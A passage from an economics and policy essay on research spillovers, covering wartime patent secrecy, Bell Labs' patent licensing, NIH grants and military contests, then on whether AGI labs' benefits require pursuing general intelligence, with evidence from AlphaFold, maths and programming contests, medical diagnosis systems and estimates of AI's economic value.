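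*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) found that the US patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the Second World War, about one for every 25 applications. At the peak, they covered over half of applications in fields such as radar and synthetic rubber.

Gross checked whether patents kept secret for longer received fewer later citations. He used the length of secrecy because officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders on a single day in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years and one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents from each year with other patents of the same year and technology.

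Later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite secret inventions from 1945 than those from 1940 when the inventions came from companies without an OSRD contract, after allowing for the difference between the years. Patent examiners added most citations at that time, so the later inventor may not have read the earlier patent. The gap in citations was largest for patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not cause people to forget the originals.

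For OSRD's own contractors he found no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

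Some of the damage lasted until at least 1960. Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war. They may just have switched to trade secrets, but Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research in those fields, because the effect was strongest among small companies and large ones usually switch more readily.

Nobody knows how much the secrecy orders harmed the country overall. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. In computing and communications, which included radar, officials made between a quarter and a third of patent applications secret from 1942 to 1944, yet OSRD's research had its largest long-run effects in electronics and communications. A few years of secrecy evidently did not stop a field from growing if it also had money, engineers and military orders.

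### Opening Bell's patents

In 1956, by contrast, a court settlement made thousands of patents free to use. They belonged to AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the American telephone network. When AT&T founded its research arm, Bell Labs, in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones, so the lab did a lot of basic science. As a result, AT&T owned many inventions it had no use for. A federal investigation in 1934 found that the company controlled 9,255 patents and was using fewer than half of them.

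The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment. To settle the case, the company agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already had agreements with it. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines the 7,820 patents affected, which were 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Anyone could already read them, so the settlement changed only who could use them and at what price. Before the settlement, the company had charged licensees between 1 and 6 per cent of a product's net sales price.

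Watzinger and colleagues matched Bell's patents with others from the same year and technology that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. Over the next five years, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent relative to the matched patents, or about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and large, old companies by only about 6 per cent. The increase may have been smaller for large companies because they could already bargain with Bell, for example by offering patents of their own. A rough calculation in the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion.

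Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase in innovation as lasting, but they found it only outside telecommunications, even though the lawsuit was about that industry and 42 per cent of the patents were most useful for making telephone equipment. The reason is probably that Bell was still its own customer. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could now use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to.

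The effects of Bell's loss of this control support that explanation. In 1984, after another lawsuit, the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell, and they began to buy from other manufacturers. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting then rose by 19 per cent relative to similar technologies. Companies unconnected with Bell accounted for the increase. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 per cent, although it produced as many important inventions as before.

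The 1956 settlement is weaker evidence that research results should generally be free. It covered patents Bell already had, and the company could still charge for later ones. After the settlement, Bell built less on its own patents and moved its research towards telephones, the only business still open to it. Other companies' gains were larger than this loss. But Bell was a regulated monopoly with a fairly secure income, so losing royalties hurt it less than it would hurt a company that depends on selling its inventions. Such a company might do much less research if it expected to have to give the results away.

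### Teaching people to make transistors

Three Bell physicists made the first working transistor, the company's most valuable invention, in 1947. In 1952, while facing an antitrust case, Bell offered to license its transistor patents to any company that paid $25,000 in advance against future royalties. It also held a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them, which over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned the technology at the course.

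Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, compared 72 transistor patents with similar patents owned by other companies. After 1952, citations of the transistor patents rose by about 135 per cent of the comparison group's average. The same method gives an increase of about 17 per cent for Bell's other patents after 1956. The transistor's effect also reached much further into other technologies, as one would expect of a component with so many uses.

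Bell's transistor course seems to have helped. Companies that sent people to it increased their citations by about six times the comparison average, though they were probably the most interested to begin with. But few companies attended, and those that didn't accounted for two thirds of the total increase. Bell published the course material as books, so a company could learn a good deal without attending.

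Royalties mattered less than expected. The 1956 settlement cut them to zero for transistor patents too, but citations to those patents did not rise further. A company that wants to build a product around someone else's invention may care more about being sure of getting a licence than about paying a small percentage. In telecommunications, citations again changed little.

A fair comparison for the transistor is hard to find, so Nagler and colleagues also compared how often different industries cited the same transistor patents. They found the jump only outside telecommunications, in markets Bell did not control. This makes it less likely that they were just measuring excitement about a great invention. But they can't tell whether licensing led to more inventions or to the same ones sooner. For example, someone would presumably have invented the integrated circuit without Kilby, but perhaps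 not by 1959.

### Basic and applied research

A spinoff argument is stronger if a programme's research is useful in many industries. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this separates basic from applied research. In their model, applied research improves products in one industry, while a basic discovery can also lead to new products in others.

An invented example shows why companies would then neglect basic research. A battery maker could spend $15 million to find out how charged particles move through a new material. The answer would be worth $10 million in batteries, $10 million in water filters and $10 million in medical sensors. The battery maker would get only the $10 million from batteries, so it would not do the research. A company that made both batteries and water filters would get $20 million, and would go ahead.

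If this is right, companies that work in more industries should put a larger share of their research money into basic work. Akcigit and colleagues found this pattern in data on French companies from 2000 to 2006. They used it, along with patent citations and other data, to estimate that the companies that pay for basic research fail to capture about 68 per cent of the value it creates across industries. The resulting mix of research harms people about as much as a 4.6 per cent cut in their consumption would.

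According to the model, companies do too much applied research because they compete to take over one another's products. A single subsidy for all research therefore does little good, since it also increases applied research. The model's best policy subsidises 49 per cent of the cost of basic research and 11 per cent of the cost of applied research. Companies would be tempted to relabel applied work as basic, but the policy still helps unless they mislabel about half of it.

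These figures depend on the model more than the Bell results do. In the main version, applied research cannot help other industries, an assumption that favours basic research. Akcigit and colleagues relaxed this assumption as a check, and they note that their framework could have shown too much or too little of either kind of research. But nobody has observed an economy switch from one subsidy to the other.

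### Evidence from medical grants

The NIH pays for both basic and applied research, so its grants offer a more direct test. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, estimated how much NIH funding adds to companies' patents. Because the NIH may put more money into fields where discoveries are already likely, they used quirks in its funding rules to isolate the effect of the money. Committees of scientists score grant applications, and the NIH ranks each one against others that the same committee has seen. Each NIH institute then funds applications roughly in order of rank until its money runs out. An application can therefore fail because its committee happened to see strong competitors, regardless of how promising its field is.

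An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or 2.7 in the version of the study published in 2019. This effect is net of any patents lost because companies left the work to the government. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, a review of the study, Ouellette (2018) considers the lack of measurable crowding out one of its firmer results. She is less sure about the value of the patents, which could be much higher than companies' market value suggests if patients gain a lot, or lower if patents often cite papers that had no real influence on them.

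Another study, by Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat, looked at over 365,000 NIH grants and found that basic grants were no more likely than applied ones to lead to patents. According to a news report on the study, *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), just over 8 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent. Many more produced papers that companies' patents later cited.

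This challenges the view that the kind of research explains most of the difference between programmes. The NIH study does not refute Akcigit and colleagues, because it measured how often research led to patents, not how many industries benefited. But scientists at the NIH, unlike those in companies, usually publish their applied research. Basic research may look good partly because people who do it tend to publish. A fair test would compare basic and applied projects that were equally open.

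### Who chooses the problems

Sponsors of research can ask for a particular technology or invite people to propose their own ideas. The US Air Force's traditional contests for small companies specified what it wanted, sometimes very narrowly. In 2018 it added open contests, in which a company could propose anything that the Air Force might find useful.

In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won contests with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open contest made a company more likely to attract venture capital, get ordinary military contracts and patent. Winning a traditional contest had no detectable effect on any of these, but it made a company more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme, which suggests that some companies had come to depend on them.

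The open contests attracted younger companies with less military business, so part of the difference may come from who applied. A larger limitation for the design position is that these benefits went to the winners. Venture capitalists back a company because they expect it to make money, so their investment is weak evidence of what other people will learn from its work.

Myers and Lanahan's study of Department of Energy grants to small companies measures what other people gain. Some American states add their own money when a local company wins one of these grants, and others don't, so similar projects get different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise. Myers and Lanahan used these differences to estimate how the money affects patenting by recipients and by everyone else working on related technologies. For every additional patent that the recipients produced, other inventors produced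 three, many of them in fields quite different from the ones the department had in mind.

The department had chosen the topics for these grants, so spillovers can evidently be large when the sponsor picks the problem, even if the companies that solve it gain less than they would from following their own ideas. Neither study makes the comparison that matters most here, between spillovers from open and prescribed topics. Applying Myers and Lanahan's method to the Air Force's two kinds of contest could provide it.

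### Four programmes compared

The table scores four programmes on how much each design feature should help results spread, according to the design position. The scores are judgements, and someone else might reasonably set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Programme | Openness | Kind of research | Who chose the problems | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Medium: NASA had a duty to share, but contractors could keep rights to inventions | Low: mostly development | Low: NASA set detailed requirements | Contractors grew but did not become more productive; national evidence is disputed |
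| Wartime research (OSRD) | Low until late 1945, then much higher | Medium: mostly applied | Medium: scientists ran it, but for military needs | 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year in the most heavily funded clusters by 1970 |
| Bell Labs | Low at first; high for transistors from 1952 and all existing patents from 1956 | High: a large share of basic science | Medium: researchers had freedom within a company's interests | Large rise in follow-up inventions, except in telecommunications |
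| NIH | High: scientists usually publish, though they can also patent | High: much basic research | High: scientists propose projects and other scientists rank them | 2.3 more private patents per $10 million, with no measurable crowding out |

The NIH and Apollo fit the pattern, as does Gazzani and colleagues' finding that patents from NIH-funded work had larger spillovers than those from NASA-funded work.

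Bell is the most informative case because the research stayed the same while the rules for using it changed. The other programmes differed from each other in dozens of ways, and the features tend to occur together. For example, a scientist who proposes a project in basic biology will probably also want to publish it. With only four programmes, we can't tell which of the NIH's three high scores matters, or whether its results spread simply because research in its field is unusually easy to turn into products.

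The wartime research doesn't fit the three features well. It was extremely secret, mostly applied and served military needs, yet it had some of the largest long-run effects anyone has measured. The end of secrecy in 1945 may explain part of this. Gross and Sampat explain the effects by agglomeration, which is not one of the three features. Access to customers isn't one either, though it decided whether Bell's free patents were useful to telephone manufacturers.

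NASA may not fit either. Apollo's low scores imply that NASA's research should have done less for productivity than other civilian research, but it did about as much if Fieldhouse and Mertens are right. The outcomes in the table are also in different units, so 2.3 patents for $10 million can't be compared with the growth of an electronics cluster.

Openness therefore has the best support of the three features, provided that people who use the results can reach a market. The evidence on who chooses the problems is good, but it mostly covers benefits to the companies that win. The case for basic research relies more on theory, and the evidence from the NIH grants weighs somewhat against it.

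A mission also limits how a programme can be designed. A weapons programme can't publish its results while an enemy could use them, and a programme that has to reach the Moon by 1970 has little time for basic research or for contractors who would rather work on something else. Its managers have most freedom over what happens to the results afterwards. They can release them once the goal no longer requires secrecy, as the Patent Office did in 1945, and they can write contracts at the start requiring contractors to license their inventions on standard terms.

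## Whether near-term benefits require aiming at general intelligence

NASA and the builders of the collider cited benefits that were by-products of their goals. AGI labs argue that their goal includes the benefits, since a system able to do most intellectual work could do medicine and engineering. Critics answer that anyone who wants better medicine should build AI for medicine. This is the direct-funding argument again, but it is easier to test with AI because general and specialised systems have now been tried on some of the same tasks.

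### The labs' argument

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to make it benefit everyone. The company wrote almost nothing about products. It said it had to work at the frontier to influence how AGI would affect society.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so if one step forward takes ten times the computing power, two steps take a hundred times. He also thought that the value of each step rises faster than its cost, in which case ever larger investments keep paying off. His economic case for this investment depends on the claim about value, and he gave no figures for it.

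Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has long described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The benefits he has named include curing all diseases and "solving" energy, according to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that specialised tools would not be enough. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, not just a better way to analyse data. If only the data analysis were automated, progress would soon be limited by how fast humans could do everything else.

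An AGI lab makes a spinoff argument when it says that its coding assistant already justifies the work, even if AGI never arrives. Much of what labs say about the benefits of their research is instead a defense of the goal itself. For example, when Amodei predicts a century of medical progress in a decade, he is giving a reason to build AGI.

### How it differs from Apollo

AI systems that fall short of general intelligence can already write code and explain a blood test, whereas an unfinished Moon rocket is useless, which is why NASA's supporters pointed to spinoffs such as water purifiers. AGI development is more like a railway that sells tickets as soon as its first ten miles are open, whether or not it ever reaches the coast. Revenue from current systems helps pay for the next ones, and private investors provide the rest of the money.

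Several objections to the spinoff argument for Apollo are weaker when applied to AGI labs. ChatGPT clearly came from OpenAI, whereas historians still argue over how much credit NASA deserves for the integrated circuit. A lab that needs customers will choose projects partly to please them, so the usefulness of its work isn't a matter of luck. The objection that the money should have gone to hospitals also has much less force when the money belongs to investors, who weren't going to donate it anyway.

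Other objections still apply. Several labs release similar models within months of one another, so the public would have lost little without any one lab. The labs together have made a much larger difference, but nobody knows how much of it universities and ordinary software companies would have made a few years later. Private money can also crowd out other work. Goolsbee's finding that research spending partly just raises scientists' pay was about federal money, but a company with rich investors can also hire a chemist away from her employer.

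Private funding also does not prove that the public gains. Investors back a lab because they expect profits, and some of those will come at the expense of rivals or people whose work is automated. Any estimate of the public benefit also has to subtract harms, which are hard to separate from the benefits of AGI labs because the same model can help both banks and thieves find security flaws.

A hospital that subscribes to a lab's model helps pay for the next model, and so for the pursuit of AGI, whereas a town that bought a NASA-derived water purifier was not paying for another Moon landing. Someone who thinks AGI would be a disaster therefore can't treat the hospital's subscription as a harmless by-product.

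Fogel's question about railways and canals applies here too, and the equivalent of the canal is specialised AI.

### The case for other goals

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects that people who say they are working towards AGI don't agree on what it is. OpenAI publicly defines it in terms of economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. A goal this loosely defined gives researchers little help in deciding which projects to drop.

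"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" describes a problem called "generality debt", which means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. A company building a program to read chest X-rays has to decide early which diseases the program should detect and how many cases it may miss. A company whose general assistant also happens to read X-rays can leave those questions until a hospital starts using it, when they are harder to settle.

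AGI is also a poor mission by the standards of Mazzucato, who supports mission-driven research, because it lacks the measurable target and deadline she asks for.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals, spread computing power more evenly among them and give outsiders more say in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. But they want to avoid uniting the field behind one vision, and they think the promise of doing so is what attracts people to AGI. They don't estimate what a more even spread of computing power would have produced, or how much it would have slowed progress on general models.

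*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the modern AI pioneer Yann LeCun, makes a more technical objection, starting from the claim that even humans aren't general. Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program can beat him easily. The paper also argues that any system has limited capacity, so one that uses all of it on a single task should beat one that also has to do everything else. It concludes that one AI should work on protein folding and a different one should fold laundry.

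Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all of those problems are meaningless noise. The ones people care about have a lot in common, so learning one can help with another, as they accept. Hassabis has similarly replied that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. By general he means able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains never have enough of these.

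Goldfeder and colleagues' position is also hard to refute, because they count it as specialisation when a model sends each piece of text to particular parts of its network, as many large models do. On that view, if a general model beats a specialist, that may only show that the general model contains a specialist. Their own goal is AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, which would do little to reassure someone worried about AGI.

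The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more concerned with how people use the idea. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use a promise that large to excuse almost any harm. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that humans won't organise themselves to stop climate change but AI might solve the problem. The four-part test requires checkable benefits, and nobody can check such a claim in advance.

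AI Now also described current models as shallow, and cited an early 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The results of 2026 make "shallow" hard to defend, though they don't settle whether scaling will lead to AGI.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to AGI for nearly the opposite reason, which is that he expects it to work. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI short of AGI can make workers more productive and even displace some of them, but that AGI could replace them one for one. He thinks companies want AGI because they will pay far more to replace an employee than to make one more productive.

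Aguirre would stop developers from combining high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy in one system, but would allow systems that are strong in any two, so he would not limit developers to narrow tools. His rule would permit AlphaFold, as well as a very capable chatbot that acts only when a person tells it to. Customer demand makes this difficult, because customers increasingly want agents that finish a day's work unsupervised.

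### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold won an international contest by a wide margin in 2020, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Defenders of AGI labs often cite it, but Goldfeder and colleagues also use it as their main example of why specialisation works better.

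AlphaFold supports critics of the spinoff argument more than its defenders, because DeepMind produced it by funding research on protein structure prediction directly. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or write code. DeepMind designed it for proteins and trained it on about 170,000 known structures from a public archive that laboratories had been filling for nearly fifty years. Training took the equivalent of one or two hundred graphics chips running for a few weeks, far less than training a large language model takes.

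The AGI goal may also have helped DeepMind recruit. The company had already hired unusually good researchers to work on general intelligence, and had spent years training systems to play games such as Go. If those researchers came because of AGI, then AlphaFold is a traditional spinoff, much like the benefits that European space contractors got from keeping skilled teams together. But a well-funded biology institute might have hired them too. In 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had no AGI mission, released a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold. The group had heard DeepMind outline its method at the contest, so its program doesn't prove that AlphaFold would have appeared as early without DeepMind, but it suggests that the delay would have been a few years rather than decades.

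AlphaFold may also be unusual. Biologists already had a large archive of known protein structures in a standard format and an agreed way to score predictions, and few other problems have both.

### Mathematics and programming

Until recently, mathematics looked like another field where specialized systems did best. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of the six in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. OpenAI's experimental general model got the same score.

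The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning. But it was still a language model, and it beat the previous year's purpose-built systems.

OpenAI ran a closer comparison in programming, described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its engineers took o1, a general reasoning model, trained it further on programming and wrote a strategy for choosing among its many attempts at each problem. This specialised version was much better than plain o1 at competitive programming, and it placed around the middle of the field under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A newer general model, o3, then scored well enough for a gold medal with no hand-written strategy.

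This gives both sides some support. Specialising o1 worked, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict, but the next general model made most of that effort obsolete within a year. A company deciding whether to build a specialised coding model has to consider how long it would stay ahead of general ones.

In 2026 general models went well beyond contests and contributed to research. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves credit for the method. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, a speedup computer scientists had sought for decades.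 According to Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, a general model that also does office work.

Specialised software still contributed to many of these results. Researchers often ran the proofs through Lean, a program that checks every step. Using a general model to generate ideas and a narrow program to catch mistakes works well in mathematics, but most other fields have no equivalent of Lean.

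Some mathematicians doubt that these results are worth as much as the headlines suggest. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but complained that companies treat these problems as benchmarks. The medalists regard solving a problem as a stand-in for understanding it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar complaint about researchers who chase top scores.

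### Which model made the diagnoses

In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had done far better than doctors on very hard cases. Whether this is a success for specialised medical AI depends on what was inside the system.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the diagnosis the others are leaning toward, and the remaining two track costs and check for errors. The models that Microsoft tried in this role in 2025 were all general: GPT, Llama, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*).

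The test used 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask questions and order tests before it commits to a diagnosis. The most useful figures appear in a Chinese account of the study, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026):

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
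| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 in MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

MAI-DxO with GPT-5 was about 47 percentage points more accurate than the doctors, and GPT-5, a general model, accounts for about 43 of those points on its own. Microsoft's medical design mattered more for cost, which it cut by about a third even without a budget limit.

MAI-DxO also correctly diagnosed some cases that GPT-5 missed on its own. One patient had been falling over for months and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, so it ordered a vitamin C test, which led to a diagnosis of scurvy.

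Specialists seem to add less as general models improve, as in the programming contest. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reported that MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across the models tested, compared with 4.3 points for GPT-5.

The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks because the doctors were mostly generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would normally give to specialists. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the gap was smaller, at about 80 per cent to 47 per cent. These caveats don't affect the comparison between GPT-5 and MAI-DxO. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital also found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*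 (2026).

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, compared three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two widely used commercial assistants for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on a set of 1,000 test items. But doctors use the clinical assistants largely to find and cite evidence, which such tests may not measure.

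Microsoft is still developing specialised models. It is working with the Mayo Clinic on a healthcare model, arguing that general models lack clinical context and long patient histories. That is plausible, because hospitals hold records that were not used to train any general model. A good test would be to compare the new model with the best general model at the time on the same 304 cases.

### What tools could do without AGI

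Individual cases can't show how much people would lose if developers stopped at tools. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate this loss by comparing two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can do their jobs, including research, and firms can make more copies of it as computing gets cheaper.

Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, output grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. Without any AI, it grew by 1.8 per cent. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy.

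Much of this gap follows from the definitions, as Sytsma acknowledges. In his model, new technology comes from researchers. A tool makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 per cent more productive, so a country with a million researchers gets the equivalent of 1.9 million at most. In Agent World, each AI researcher adds to the total, and many of the simulations have millions or billions of AI workers by 2045, more than any tool could match under the 90 per cent ceiling. That ceiling may be too low, since AlphaFold has predicted over 200 million protein structures, more than laboratories could have determined. But knowing a protein's shape is only one step in making a drug.

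The large gains also come late. Where AI made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. These figures are therefore a reason to want AGI, if it is safe, but they give little support to the spinoff argument, which is about benefits that arrive before AGI.

Sytsma assumes that AGI is safe and calculates how valuable the extra safety of tools would have to be for a government to choose them. It would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output, depending on how risk-averse the government is. This is less than an economy 3.6 times the size might suggest, because most of the extra output arrives towards 2045 and he discounts it at 8 per cent a year. For the least risk-averse government, his formula implies that a 10 per cent chance of losing everything at the outset would cancel the advantage of Agent World. That calculation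 ignores everything after 2045, which would add to both the gains from AGI and the loss from a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's essay argues that most of the value of AI will come from doing ordinary jobs, whereas Hassabis and Amodei talk mostly about research. Epoch AI calculates that public and private research together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. That is about a fifth of the total, since output per hour of labour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

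This is a better argument for generality than the labs' own. A specialised tool can be excellent at proteins, but ordinary jobs mix emails, spreadsheets, phone calls and odd requests, and building a separate tool for each would be impractical. It also means that much of the benefit would come from replacing workers, which Aguirre objects to, so he and Epoch AI largely agree about what AGI is for.

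Epoch AI may underrate the value of research, because research's share of past growth doesn't show what additional research would be worth. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates suggest that more civilian research would be worth far more than it costs. If AI made research much cheaper, people would do much more of it.

Epoch AI replies that research is hard to automate. It judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require only abstract reasoning. The rest involve work such as preparing tissue samples. Mathematics doesn't require this kind of work, which probably helps explain why AI has got much further there than in curing diseases.

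Relying on sales also gives labs less reason to pursue cures than to automate office work. Whoever does research captures only part of its value, as Arrow explained, but an employer will pay directly for an agent that processes invoices. A lab that depends on customers will tend to build what they pay for, which makes its products useful but steers them away from the benefits its founders talk about most.

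### Three questions that people merge

The labs often treat evidence that general models are useful as evidence for building AGI. In doing so, they skip three questions that have different answers.

General training helps in mathematics, programming and diagnosis, where the relevant knowledge exists largely as text. In each field, most of the capability came from a general model, and specialised design made the model better or cheaper. General training did not help with proteins in 2020, because the data were of a very particular kind and DeepMind had plenty of them. A company with a similar archive, of weather records for example, should still consider a specialised model.

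The evidence that near-term benefits require aiming at AGI is much weaker. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 while trying to improve machine translation. On the other hand, OpenAI spent heavily on making language models larger before there was much of a market for them, while Google, which had the same technology and far more money, was slower to turn it into products. Belief in AGI probably made general models arrive some years earlier. That belief matters less now because customers will pay for better models whatever a lab's founders believe.

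Dropping the goal might also change very little. A company that wanted only to sell a better office assistant would make it more capable, then more independent, then able to handle more kinds of work, and would end up close to OpenAI's definition of AGI without aiming at it. This is a problem for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want researchers to choose different goals. Aguirre would instead limit what the finished system can do, whatever its developers were aiming for.

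For many uses, people don't need larger models to benefit from the ones that exist. More than a year after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft was still preparing to test its diagnostic system on real emergency patients. 字母榜 describes a Google trial in which only 98 patients talked to a medical AI and then saw a doctor. Those patients next need more trials, access to medical records and someone to take responsibility for mistakes, none of which a larger model provides.

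Larger models bring new benefits, as the proofs of 2026 show, but a pause in scaling would not take away what people already have. Pausing alone would hurt a lab, because its customers could switch to a rival's newer model within months. This commercial reason to keep scaling can be strong even when a lab's customers have barely begun to use the model they are paying for.

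## How large the AGI labs' near-term benefits are

The labs' current models are very widely used. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Like NASA's lists of success stories, these counts show that people benefit from the technology, but not how much that benefit is worth.

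Estimates of AI use at work depend on whether the survey asks firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025, in which about 18 per cent of firms used AI but 41 per cent of individuals said they used it for work. Part of the gap arises because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that the share of firms using AI rises from 18 to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

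Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the Census Bureau's figure for AI use had reached 25 per cent of US business establishments by December 2026, and over 60 per cent in computing and publishing. That figure counts an office where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised all its work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks its surveys, measures how often people use AI. It reports that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

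### What people would want to be paid to stop

Most people use chatbots for free, so the labs' revenue is a poor guide to what users gain. A better measure is consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Economists can estimate it by asking people how much money they would want for giving the thing up. Someone who would want $50 to go without a free chatbot for a month has a surplus of $50. Someone who pays $20 for a month's subscription would save that $20 by giving it up, so if she would want another $30 to do so, her surplus is $30. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that economists therefore don't need to subtract the subscription price from people's answers.

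Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for one sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gave them a demand curve, and the area under it gave the average value of a month's access. They multiplied this by the number of adult users and by twelve to get the total annual value. Collis had earlier made a similar estimate for 2024.

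| Period | US users | Average value per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |

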